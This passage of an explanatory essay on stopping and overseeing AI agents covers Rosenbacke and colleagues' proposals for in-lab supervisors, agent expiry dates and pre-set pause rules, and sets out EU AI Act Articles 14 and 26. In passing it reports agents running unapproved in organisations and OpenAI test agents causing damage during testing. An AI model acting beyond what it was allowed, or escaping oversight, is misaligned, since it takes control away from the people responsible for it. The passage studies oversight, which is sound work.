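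Knight had no rule for when technicians could disconnect the router, so their authority was unclear. At OpenAI in June, the main gap was information, since staff saw the activity but misjudged its importance. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no information until it searched its records. Independence is harder to assess from the published accounts, but in every case the people who could have ordered a stop worked for the company that would have lost time or money from it.

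Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each leading AI laboratory, paid from a common fund and able to halt certain actions, such as letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The evaluators that laboratories have agreed to admit can inspect and report but cannot stop anything. However, a supervisor with the power to stop something may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, yet it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies to show that somebody has used or tested a stop, or to disclose that nobody has.

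They would also give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it. This addresses the agents that an overseer has forgotten or never knew about. In one survey they cite, 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and they advise treating the figure as rough.

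Another way to shorten the decision is to make it beforehand. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move by a set amount, so nobody has to debate it during a panic. OpenAI has adopted a milder rule for its most serious alerts. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the doubtful alert of 27 June would probably have led to a pause.

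Rules like this still leave people to decide what counts as a serious alert and who may override it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that rules move discretion rather than remove it, and that the theories they draw on do not prove their measures would work. Naming a responsible person can also make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing the sickest, and they would judge decision-makers on how they decided rather than on the result.

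### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already treats a stop control as only one part of oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

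- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article thus requires both the power to stop a component and enough understanding to know when to use it. It does not require anyone to trace a decision through a network's weights, so an opaque component could comply if its overseers had good evidence about its abilities and limits. The safe-state requirement resembles Critch and Krueger's handoff, because a halt that leaves the work in a dangerous condition would not satisfy it. The power to override or reverse an output is close to countermanding. A benefits officer could use it to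 cancel a wrong refusal, but that would not undo the months the applicant had spent without money.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This covers part of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call institutional control, but the article does not require those people to be independent of the organisation.

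These duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's test agents even if it had been in force and they had been in Europe. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and these agents did their damage at that stage.
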